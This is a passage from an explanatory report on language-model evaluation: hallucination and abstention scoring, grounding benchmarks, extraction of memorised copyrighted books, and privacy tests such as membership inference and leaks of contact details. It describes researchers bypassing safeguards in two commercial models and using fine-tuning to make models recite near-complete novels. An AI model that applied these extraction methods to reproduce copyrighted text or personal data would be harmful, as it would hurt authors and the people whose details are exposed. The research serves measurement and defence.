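Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. Under the closed rubric, the remedy cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9% and GPT-5's from 44% to 14%. But accuracy also fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. Under the open rubric, the remedy improved every score in the table.

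The accuracy gains under the open rubric need some care, because they came from a different procedure than the one that had lowered accuracy. Abstaining had no benefit when errors carried no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The net scores are a fairer comparison, because for those scores the model abstained under both rubrics.

Stating the rule also helped without the remedy. GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, which suggests that these models could recognise some of their doubtful answers but did not withhold them by default. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the remedy, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

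The experiment shows which behaviour a test would favour, but not whether developers who adopted open rubrics would produce models that hallucinate less in ordinary use. People seldom say in ordinary use how much an error would matter to them, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge as an advantage of closed rubrics. They also note that sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstained leaves no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess 1950".

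### Long answers split into single claims

A question about a birthday has one answer, but a request for a biography produces dozens of statements, some true and some false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method for scoring such answers:

1. The model writes a biography of a person who has a Wikipedia article.
2. A second model splits the biography into claims that each contain one piece of information. "She was born in Leeds in 1950 and taught chemistry" becomes three claims, about the place, the year and the subject.
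3. A checker compares each claim with Wikipedia and marks it as supported or unsupported.

The score for one biography is

supported claims ÷ all claims

and the final score is the average over all the people about whom the model wrote something. Abstentions do not count. When human checkers applied the method, 58% of ChatGPT's claims had support, compared with 71% for Perplexity, which searched the web. Those systems date from early 2023, so the figures are useful mainly as a record of how the method began. Scores were lower for less well-known people, as the theorem on facts seen once would suggest.

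The method measures only whether the claims are right, and not how much the answer tells the reader. A biography with 40 claims, of which 36 have support, scores 90%. A biography with five safe claims scores 100%. Google DeepMind's *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) deals with this by adding a second quantity, recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number a reader is assumed to want, up to a maximum of 1. The combined score is

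2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

where precision is the original share of supported claims. With K set at 40, the long biography has a precision and recall of 0.9 and scores 0.9. The short one has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.125, and scores 0.22. The choice of K matters a good deal, since with K at 5 the short biography would win.

Splitting an answer also creates errors. A claim such as "he won the prize in 1987" can't be checked if the splitting program doesn't record who "he" is. If a biography mixes up two people with the same name, each claim may be true of one of them, so checking the claims separately can miss the mistake. A true claim also counts as unsupported if it isn't in Wikipedia, so the score measures only agreement with Wikipedia.

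### Answers checked against a supplied source

Grounding tests avoid the last problem because they only check whether a given document supports the answer. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, released in December 2024, has 1,719 tasks, each with a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three language models from different companies grade every response. They first disqualify responses that don't properly address the request, so a model can't score well with short, evasive replies. They then check whether the document supports every claim in the remaining responses. The score is the share of responses that pass both steps, averaged over the three graders. The best model at launch scored 83.6%.

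The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard on which models summarise documents. A classifier trained for this purpose checks whether each summary is consistent with its document, and the hallucination rate is the share of inconsistent summaries. On the original short documents, the best models had rates of around 1%. Vectara introduced longer and more difficult documents in November 2025, and several leading models then had rates above 10%.

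These rates are not comparable with claim-by-claim scores. If 1% of claims are unsupported and errors occur independently, about 5% of summaries with five claims and 18% of summaries with twenty claims will contain at least one error. A model that writes longer summaries can therefore have a higher hallucination rate on Vectara's measure even if the share of its claims that are unsupported is no higher.

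Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used human annotators instead of a classifier to find hallucinations in *RAGTruth*, a collection of nearly 18,000 responses from six models. The annotators marked the exact words that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. The responses included news summaries, answers based on retrieved passages and descriptions of businesses written from structured records. The business descriptions contained hallucinations most often. The collection is more useful for testing automatic checkers than for ranking current models, because the six models date from 2023.

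Newer tests apply the same idea to professional work. In Artificial Analysis' version of a test from the legal AI company Harvey, models complete 120 legal tasks, and three graders check the resulting documents. Work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This rule is closer to a client's view than an average over claims, because a single invented clause can make a whole contract unsafe to use.

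### Errors by graders and in reference answers

Nearly all these tests use a language model to grade answers, and these graders make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language-model graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. Artificial Analysis chose a Gemini model as its first grader for AA-Omniscience because the model agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did.

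In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grader for AA-Omniscience and two other tests to GPT-5.6 Luna and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than one point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. This is reassuring about the index as a whole but less so about AA-Omniscience, because a change on one test can be larger than its effect on an average of several.

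Reference answers can be wrong too. OpenAI had a third person answer a sample of SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the questions were faulty. These faults matter little for a model with 40% accuracy, but more for one that is nearly always right. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 2 wrongly and abstains on 8. Its hallucination rate is 2 of the 10 questions it did not answer correctly, or 20%. If the reference answers to 3 of the 90 are wrong, the grader records 87 correct and 5 wrong. The model's accuracy falls by three points, but its hallucination rate almost doubles, to 38%. As models improve, differences in hallucination rate will therefore depend more on the quality of the test.

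Published questions can also leak into training data. When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. If models later score clearly higher on the public questions, contamination will be a likely cause.

### Models that abstain too much

A model can get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth of 36 on net score at launch, though the most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions. Very small models have, however, had some of the lowest hallucination rates. MiniCPM5-1B at one point had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, and LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest on version 1.1, 8%. Small models generally know much less than large ones, so these low rates more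 likely reflect frequent abstention than wide knowledge. Partial answers also lower the rate, so a model could improve its result by rounding numbers.

One way to detect excessive abstention is to make a model guess and check how many of the extra answers are right. When GPT-5-mini had to guess on SimpleQA, its abstentions fell by 61.7 percentage points, while its correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Abstaining on those questions was therefore better than guessing, unless wrong answers carry almost no penalty.

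Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more often, on about a third of the questions judging by the scores above. When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so roughly one in four of the answers it had withheld was correct. Under a penalty of 1, abstaining was still better on average, but a user who could easily check the answers would have missed some correct ones.

### Difficult trivia and ordinary use

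The questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are deliberately difficult, so models' error rates on them are much higher than a user would normally encounter. GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% in 2025 meant that when it failed to get an expert-level question right, with no access to any source, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining to answer. It did not mean that 81% of all its statements were false.

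OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o alone. A chatbot that searches can still misread a page or rely on a false one. Tests of grounding are better than tests of memory at detecting misreading.

A model's stored knowledge still affects how well it searches. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question in which "MCP" clearly stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that lacks this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Jackson and colleagues also argue that a model needs to detect the limits of its knowledge to decide when a search is worth the time and cost.

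A chatbot with search must still abstain sometimes, because some facts are not on the web. If the local history site closes and nobody else has recorded the schoolteacher's birthday, the chatbot can only guess the date or say that it doesn't know.

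## Extraction tests: recovering memorised text from released models

Extraction tests check whether a model reproduces its training text too accurately, whereas question tests check for wrong answers. Researchers can run extraction tests on a model they did not build if they have text that the model probably trained on. They have recovered nearly all of some novels but disagree about how long a match must be before it counts as evidence.

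### The standard test

The standard test splits 100 tokens of known training text in half. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, and the model continues by always picking the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted only if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure in both research and developers' release reports.

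A match of 50 tokens, about 37 words, almost never happens by chance unless the text follows a pattern such as counting, whereas a five-word match easily can. If a writer had only two plausible choices for each word, there would be 32 ways to write the next five words but about 137 billion ways to write the next 37. Real sentences are less regular than this, but the number of alternatives still multiplies with each word.

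The share of passages that a model completes is its extraction rate, which depends heavily on how often the chosen passages occurred in training.

### How often a passage would appear

The standard test gives a yes or no for each passage, but a chatbot that picks tokens at random may produce the passage in only some of its answers. *Probabilistic extraction* measures how often. It multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token:

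p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct token given all the correct tokens before it. The tester can get all 50 probabilities from a single pass of the known passage through the model, without generating any text.

Small differences per token have a large effect over 50 tokens. The table assumes that every token in the passage has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Passage appears in one sample | Within 10 samples | Within 100 samples |
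|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 55% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 5% | 40% |
| 0.87 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |

Every passage in the table would pass the standard test, because a token with a probability above 0.5 is always the most probable one. But sampling from the model would produce the passage in the third row only about once in 200 attempts.

The standard test can also miss a passage that the model often produces under random sampling. Suppose 49 of the passage's 50 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.45, while a wrong token in the same place has 0.50. A program that always picks the most probable token will get that one wrong, so the passage fails the test. With random sampling, the exact passage would appear in about 27% of attempts.

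Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, reproduces one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly in about one of every seven samples. The standard test misses this passage because the model's most probable continuation differs slightly from the book.

Like von Arx and Dieudonné, they count a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.1%. For a 50-token passage, this requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. A chatbot with millions of users could output a passage with a one-in-a-thousand probability quite often, but only if users happened to enter the 50 tokens that come before it.

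### Allowing for small differences

Exact matching also counts a copy with one changed comma as a failure. *Near-verbatim* extraction allows a limited number of edits. Cooper and colleagues mainly use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one passage into the other. They accept up to five edits in 50 tokens.

The risk is then the combined probability of every acceptable version, and there are too many versions to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with at most two tokens replaced. Counting matches among generated samples would work, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that a reliable figure for a passage at the 0.1% threshold would take about 100,000 samples.

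Their alternative adapts beam search, an old method that follows several promising continuations at once:

1. The program starts from the 50-token prompt and considers only the 40 most probable next tokens at each step, a common setting for generating text.
2. It extends each continuation in every permitted way, keeps the 20 most probable results and repeats the step. With 20 continuations and 40 tokens, it compares 800 candidates each time.
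3. At the fiftieth token it keeps all 800 candidates, selects those within five edits of the original and adds up their probabilities.

The total is a lower bound, because the program may have dropped other acceptable versions. It is still a useful estimate, because the program is likely to keep any version with a probability of at least 0.1%. Such a version can depart from the model's most probable token at most nine times in 50 tokens, since any other token has a probability of at most one half, and ten factors of one half multiply to less than 0.1%. For one passage with a probability of roughly 1%, the search found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, using about as much compute as 20 samples.

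The choice of measure makes a large difference to the result. Cooper and colleagues applied four versions of the test to OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data:

| What counts as extraction | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Matching text has a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

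A developer could accurately report an extraction rate of 0.61% or one more than four times as high, depending on how strict the test's rules are. As a negative control, the researchers ran the same tests on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model was trained. The rates stayed close to zero, so the looser rules had not simply added false positives.

The gap between measures can be wider for books. In tests of Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* counted as extractable only when the researchers allowed edits. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 the program considered. One passage differed from the reference copy only in the spacing around a dash, and versions within five edits of it had a combined probability of about 78%.

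Cooper and colleagues suggest that such differences may come from training on several editions of the novel. A tester with a different edition from the one the model memorised could easily conclude that the model had memorised very little. The undercount also grew with model size. Allowing edits added only 76 passages for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

### From passages to whole books

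A 50-token test cannot show whether a model would reproduce a whole chapter, and exact matching is useless for text that long. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.98, its chance of reproducing a 1,000-token passage exactly is about two in a billion, although a reader might find a typical output almost indistinguishable from the original. Tests on books therefore generate the text in stages and tolerate small errors.

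Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), whose work Ahmed and colleagues summarise, ran such a test to extract the near-complete copy of the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B. They used a version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions. They could also choose how the program picked each token, and they used beam search, which produced the same text on every run.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test. Their makers train them to hold conversations, so they often don't continue from half a sentence, and they may refuse to output copyrighted text or block it. They also seldom provide the probabilities that the other tests need.

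Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused or indicated that the book had ended, or until they reached a limit on requests. In the main tests, they supplied no other text from the book. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 before either would continue the text, but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3.

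### Scoring a book-length output

To score the results, they defined *nv-recall*, short for near-verbatim recall. A program calculates it in four steps:

1. It finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the output.
2. It joins neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words, then discards anything shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then discards anything shorter than 100 words.
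4. It adds up the matching words that are left and divides the total by the number of words in the book.

Suppose an output contains 60 consecutive words of an 80,000-word novel, then one wrong word, then the next 70 words of the novel. The program joins the two runs and counts 130 words, leaving out the wrong one. Elsewhere the output contains an isolated exact run of 90 words, which the program discards because it is shorter than 100 words. The score is 130 ÷ 80,000, or about 0.16%.

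This measure is cautious. It drops the 90-word run, can miss passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order, and counts each passage only once however often it appears. However, it does not penalise surplus text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97.5% on *The Great Gatsby* even though its output contained long stretches of the novel more than once.

### Results for four commercial models

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

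| Model | nv-recall | Longest near-verbatim block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Even the lowest score represents about 3,200 words. GPT-4.1 reproduced much of the first chapter and then refused to go on.

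The novel was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tested 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily. Even so, most experiments on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to produce almost complete books. It recovered at least 94% of four books, two of which were out of copyright, and at least 32% of three others. No model got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel.

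Grok 3's low score of 1.3% on *A Game of Thrones* still corresponds to about 3,700 words, because the novel is so long. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same book, although it wrote scenes with the right characters and similar events. A reader might well recognise the story, but no passage was both long enough and close enough to the original to count as extraction.

The negative control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue its opening, which supports the procedure as a whole. But because every attempt stopped at the opening, the control did not test how nv-recall scores a long output on an unfamiliar book. The 100-word minimum is the main protection against false alarms for such outputs.

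The table does not rank the models by risk, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mainly reported the run that recovered the most text. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly changed the score. The researchers informed the four companies in September 2025 and found in December that the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced the four tested models, and these results can't be carried over to the replacements.

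### The dispute over match length

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher figures, which led to an argument about what counts as memorisation. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. They first fine-tuned the models, training them further on new examples, to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then supplied summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data and collected 100 outputs for each passage.

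In one study, fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels still produced long passages by more than 30 other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had produced no run of more than 26 words from any of the books.

Their measure, *bmc@5*, is the share of a book's words that fall within a match of at least five words in any of the outputs, excluding stretches of five or more words that also appear in the prompt. A book can therefore reach a high score through thousands of short matches scattered over 100 attempts at each passage.

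Cooper, who co-wrote both book studies described above, objected that five words is far below the usual minimum of 50 tokens. Adding up matches that are each too short does not make the total reliable. He found that 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage between 20% and 51% but no run longer than 20 words.

Liu and colleagues publish run lengths alongside coverage, and these show how far the two can diverge:

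| Book and model | Coverage (bmc@5) | Longest run in one output | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Never Let Me Go*, GPT-4o | 60.8% | 225 words | 117 |
| *Conversations with Friends*, GPT-4o | 45.1% | 21 words | 1 |
| *Conversations with Friends*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.5% | 19 words | 0 |
| *Americanah*, GPT-4o | 38.5% | 212 words | 30 |

GPT-4o's coverage was higher for *Conversations with Friends* than for *Americanah*, but its runs were longer for *Americanah*. Run length is much stronger evidence of memorisation, because a 212-word run is very unlikely to be a coincidence, while a novel in plain modern English contains many five-word phrases that any fluent writer might use.

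Cooper's other main objection is that the prompts can supply words that are then counted as memorised. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Ellen and Tom walked back to the harbour", and the summary reads "Ellen, with her brother Tom, walked slowly back to the harbour". A model could produce the novel's exact sentence by shortening the summary. The prompt and the sentence share no run of five words, so the program would exclude nothing and count an eight-word match. Liu and colleagues report that their summaries contained, on average, 57% of the proper names in a passage.

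Cooper asked for a negative control that runs the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. This would expose false matches caused by coincidence or by the prompt.

He does accept the long matches. A run of 200 words is far too long for a model to have assembled from a summary by chance. The disagreement is therefore about how much of each book the models had memorised, not about whether fine-tuning can bring out memorised text.

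### Checks on the coverage score

The current version of Liu and colleagues' paper does not cite Cooper's critique, but it contains several checks that are relevant to it. In one, the researchers compared each of 30 books with the outputs for unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, compared with 35.2% when the models had been fine-tuned on the same author's other books and 48.5% when they had been fine-tuned on Murakami.

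Coincidence alone therefore can't explain the results, though it may inflate them. If chance matches cover 11.1% of the words that a model has not memorised, a score of 35.2% corresponds to true coverage of about 27%, and 48.5% to about 42%. This rough correction doesn't account for any help the model got from the prompt, because the outputs in the check came from summaries of a different book.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether passages with more detailed summaries produced longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, they found almost no relationship, with every correlation within 0.09 of zero. This is good evidence that the summaries did not cause the long matches. But the test used only the longest match for each passage, so it does not show what caused the short matches that Cooper disputes.

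A third check replaced the real books in fine-tuning with computer-generated stories. Liu and colleagues describe extraction after this training as near zero and conclude that the task of expanding summaries did not cause their main results. Cooper points out that GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* still rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest matching run stayed at 18 words. Because coverage can triple without any longer matches, it is hard to interpret as the share of a book that a model has memorised.

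Other evidence in the paper favours memorisation. Coverage was higher for books with more ratings on the book-review site Goodreads (rank correlation 0.70). Popular books probably appear more often in training data, and it is not obvious why their summaries would reveal more of the original wording. The three models also had similar coverage for the same books, but this is weaker evidence because all three received the same summaries, including any original phrases those summaries revealed.

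None of these checks uses books published after the models were trained, so nobody can yet determine how much of the coverage is false. The long runs show that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce books it had largely not reproduced before. The matches behind the 85–90% figure come from many separate outputs, and putting them in order would require the book itself, so the figure does not mean that a user could obtain nine-tenths of a novel in readable form. Cooper estimates that the experiment generated text equivalent to more than 24,000 books.

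The researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by recalculating coverage with a minimum of 37 words and publishing it beside the five-word figure.

### Positive results, negative results and comparisons

A long match on distinctive text is strong evidence that the model trained on that text, or something very close to it, and stored it in its weights. It does not show which copy the model learned from. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest runs they had recovered. About 90% of the runs over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the researchers ignored capitalisation and punctuation. Most of the long runs could in principle have come from web pages, although almost all of the books also appear in known collections of pirated books.

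One successful extraction does not show how often ordinary users would see the text. The tester would need to know how likely the model is to produce it under realistic prompts and settings. A model that recites a novel after hundreds of requests and $120 of computation poses a different practical risk from one that does so in reply to a casual question.

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because it applies only to the prompts and settings the tester tried. For example, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after one chapter, but when Ahmed and colleagues started from the openings of other chapters, they recovered memorised text that the main test had missed.

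Post-training can also hide memorised text without removing it. Liu and colleagues recovered runs of up to 2,680 words from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B. Coverage was as high as 92% in that version and fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the version trained to follow instructions, but further fine-tuning raised it to between 50% and 80%. The coverage figures share the weaknesses of the five-word measure, but a run of 2,680 words is too long to be a coincidence.

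A tester can still estimate an upper limit on the probability that a particular prompt produces a match. If 300 independent samples contain no match, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples without a match. This helps a deployer judge what customers are likely to see, provided the test prompts resemble those that customers write, but it does not show that the text is absent from the weights.

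To compare models, a tester must use the same passages, matching rule, settings and number of attempts for each. Suppose model A produces a passage in 5% of samples and model B in 1%. If the tester samples A ten times and B a hundred times, the chance of finding the passage is 40% for A but 63% for B, so the test is more likely to detect memorisation in B even though B produces the passage less often.

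Cooper and colleagues compared three sizes of OLMo 2 and found that extraction rates rise with size. The comparison is fair because they kept these conditions fixed. It is harder to compare models from different companies fairly, even with identical tests, because their training data differ. A model may fail to reproduce a novel because it is less prone to memorisation, because a filter blocks the text or because its developer never trained it on the book. An outside tester usually can't tell which reason applies.

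## Privacy tests: personal data and membership in the training set

Phone numbers are too short for the usual 50-token extraction test, so privacy tests need other safeguards against coincidental matches. A developer can plant random secrets in the training data and measure how strongly the finished model favours them. Researchers with a copy of the training data can prompt the model for contact details and check its answers. They can also use membership inference to estimate whether a particular record was in the training data.

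### Exposure of a planted secret

Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure called *exposure* in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). Before training, the developer adds a sentence such as "The door code is 482915" to the data, with six digits chosen at random. After training, a program calculates the probability that the model gives to each of the million possible codes in that sentence and ranks them from most to least probable. Then

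exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of codes that someone working down the list would have to try.

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without training on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
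| 100,000 | 3.3 bits | 1 in 10 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 bit | 1 in 2 |

The last column follows from the random choice of digits. There is no reason for other training text to make 482915 more likely than any other code, so without the planted sentence it could appear anywhere in the ranking. The developer therefore knows the false-alarm rate in advance, which is rarely possible with real personal data.

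Users may never see a secret that has high exposure. Suppose the model gives the planted code a probability of three in a million and every other code about one in a million. The exposure is at its maximum of about 20 bits, but the model would complete the sentence correctly only about three times in a million attempts. Exposure is most useful as an early warning, while the developer can still change the training. Scores for different kinds of secret are not directly comparable because the maximum depends on the format. It is about 20 bits for a six-digit code and 13 for a four-digit one.

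### False alarms in membership inference

A membership test scores each record and flags those above a threshold as members of the training set. Its true-positive rate is the share of actual members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Even a test with a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags 10,000 patient records if an investigator tests a million and none of them was in the training data. The table adds two cases in which some of the records were in the training data and the test detects 7.5% of those records.

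| Members among a million records | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 75 | 9,990 | 0.7% |
| 500,000 | 37,500 | 5,000 | 88% |

Researchers often test equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the last row, but the same test would be nearly useless for finding a thousand patients among a million.

Researchers use the AUC, or area under the curve, to compare tests without choosing a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Hubble results use this scale.

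### Why simple membership tests do little better than chance

The simplest tests use the probability that the model gives to a record, because training on a record tends to raise that probability. But the model can still give a conventional cover letter it never saw a higher probability than an eccentric one it trained on. A single training pass over a huge collection usually changes a record's probability by much less than the existing differences between records. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise attributes the weak results on large models to bigger datasets and fewer training passes.

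In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran eight tests on multilingual models, using passages that contained email addresses. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.60. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so pure guessing would average a little over 0.5.

Some earlier studies had reported an AUC of about 0.8. Many of them used documents from before a model's training cutoff as members and later documents as non-members, so a test could succeed by detecting newer topics and names rather than membership.

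### Stronger tests with reference models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated whether the tests were too weak or the task was too hard. They used a method that corrects for how predictable each record is:

1. They trained many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection, so that about half of these models had trained on any given record.
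2. For each record, they compared the prediction errors of the models that had trained on it with those of the models that had not.
3. They scored the record by which group the target model's error resembled more.

A conventional cover letter is easy for both groups, so its predictability no longer looks like evidence of membership.

The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each main test. After one pass over a training set of the size usually recommended for the model, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Using 256 reference models instead of 128 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

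Repetition made the test more effective. Over ten passes through the training data, the AUC for a model with 140 million weights rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Wei and colleagues also found that tests that need less computation worked better on text with more copies in the training data. A test based on a passage's least expected tokens raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.73 for test questions with four copies, but reached only 0.58 for those with one copy.

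Many individual verdicts in Hayes and colleagues' experiments were also unstable. Retraining the target model on the same records in a different order could change a record's verdict from "member" to "non-member". The test is therefore poor evidence of whether any one person's record was in the training set, even where its average performance is clearly better than chance.

The test was more accurate for the 1,000 records with the highest scores, of which 713 were members. But half of all the records tested were members. If only 1% had been, about 2.4% of records with scores that high would have been members. None of the 713 was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of appearing in the output. Membership tests and extraction tests therefore can't replace each other.

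Few outsiders could train 128 copies of a commercial model. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what tests that use less computation could achieve in the same setting, though the limit may differ for much larger models.

### Fine-tuned models and whole datasets

Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small collection, such as a hospital's letters, so it should leave a stronger trace of each record than pretraining does. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs from about 0.57 to 0.72, somewhat better than those for simple tests on pretrained models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the tests found about 1% to 7.5% of members. The table of patient records above uses the top of this range.

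Newer tests combine the scores of many records to determine whether a whole dataset was in the training data. Suppose membership raises a record's score by a tenth of the normal variation between records. A test on single records then has an AUC of about 0.53. But if a publisher compares the average score of 10,000 of its articles with that of 10,000 similar articles it kept private, the difference is about seven times the expected random error.

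The comparison works only if the private articles match the others in kind and date, and the calculation assumes that the scores are independent. The comparison could help a publisher show that a developer used its archive, but it would not help a patient who wants to know about a single record.

### How many real contact details a model reveals

Early extraction studies showed that models can disclose real people's details. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported recovering more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about $200, some of which also contained personal details.

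To measure a recovery rate, a tester needs to know how many details were in the training data. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) used the Enron emails, roughly half a million messages from a bankrupt energy company, some of which are in The Pile. They compiled 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from these messages, then sent 5,000 prompts in each of 63 runs to seven older open models trained on The Pile.

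Most of the contact details that a model produces are invented. With prompts such as "please send an email to", GPT-Neo-1.3B generated an average of 1,632 different email addresses per run, of which 27 were on the researchers' list of Enron addresses. Counting every correctly formatted address as a leak could therefore overstate the leak about sixtyfold. The true number may be higher than 27, because The Pile also contains other addresses, which the researchers did not check for.

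Repetition had a large effect on which details leaked. The table gives the share that at least one of the 63 runs recovered.

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

The plumber's number, with forty copies, would be in the group with a 6.4% recovery rate. Recovery was nearly certain in some of the Hubble tests, but those prompts contained most of a person's biography, while Makhlouf and colleagues did not direct their prompts at particular people.

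Larger models leaked more. Four models that differed only in size were prompted with email headers in which every field was blank. The number of real email addresses recovered per run rose from 1 for the smallest (70 million weights) to 263 for the largest of the four (1.4 billion). For GPT-J-6B, the largest model tested, blank headers recovered 374 real addresses per run, almost as many as the 413 recovered with prompts that began with twelve words from a real training email. The real text helped much more with phone numbers, where it recovered 180, compared with 76 with blank headers.

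*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) reports that models leaked Twitter handles far more often than email addresses, and email addresses more often than phone numbers. In the Enron data, however, the runs recovered 4.0% of the phone numbers and 2.1% of the email addresses. A recovery rate for one kind of detail in one collection therefore does not reliably predict the rates for other details or collections. Extraction also carried over between languages, so testing only in English could miss some leaks.

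### Distinguishing memory from guesswork and web search

If a chatbot gives the plumber's correct number, it may have memorised the number, guessed it or found it online. To check whether it looked the number up, the tester turns off web search and any connection to documents, then starts a new conversation in which nobody has mentioned the number. If the chatbot no longer gives the number, it probably came from a web page or a document.

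Guessing is harder to rule out for contact details because they follow patterns. If the prompt reveals all but the last four digits of a phone number, a single random guess is right once in 10,000 times, and at least one of 1,000 independent guesses is right almost 10% of the time. A guess is more likely to match somebody's number than one particular person's. If a company has 3,000 phone lines whose numbers all begin with the same six digits, a model that has learned only those six digits and picks the last four at random will produce a working company number 30% of the time.

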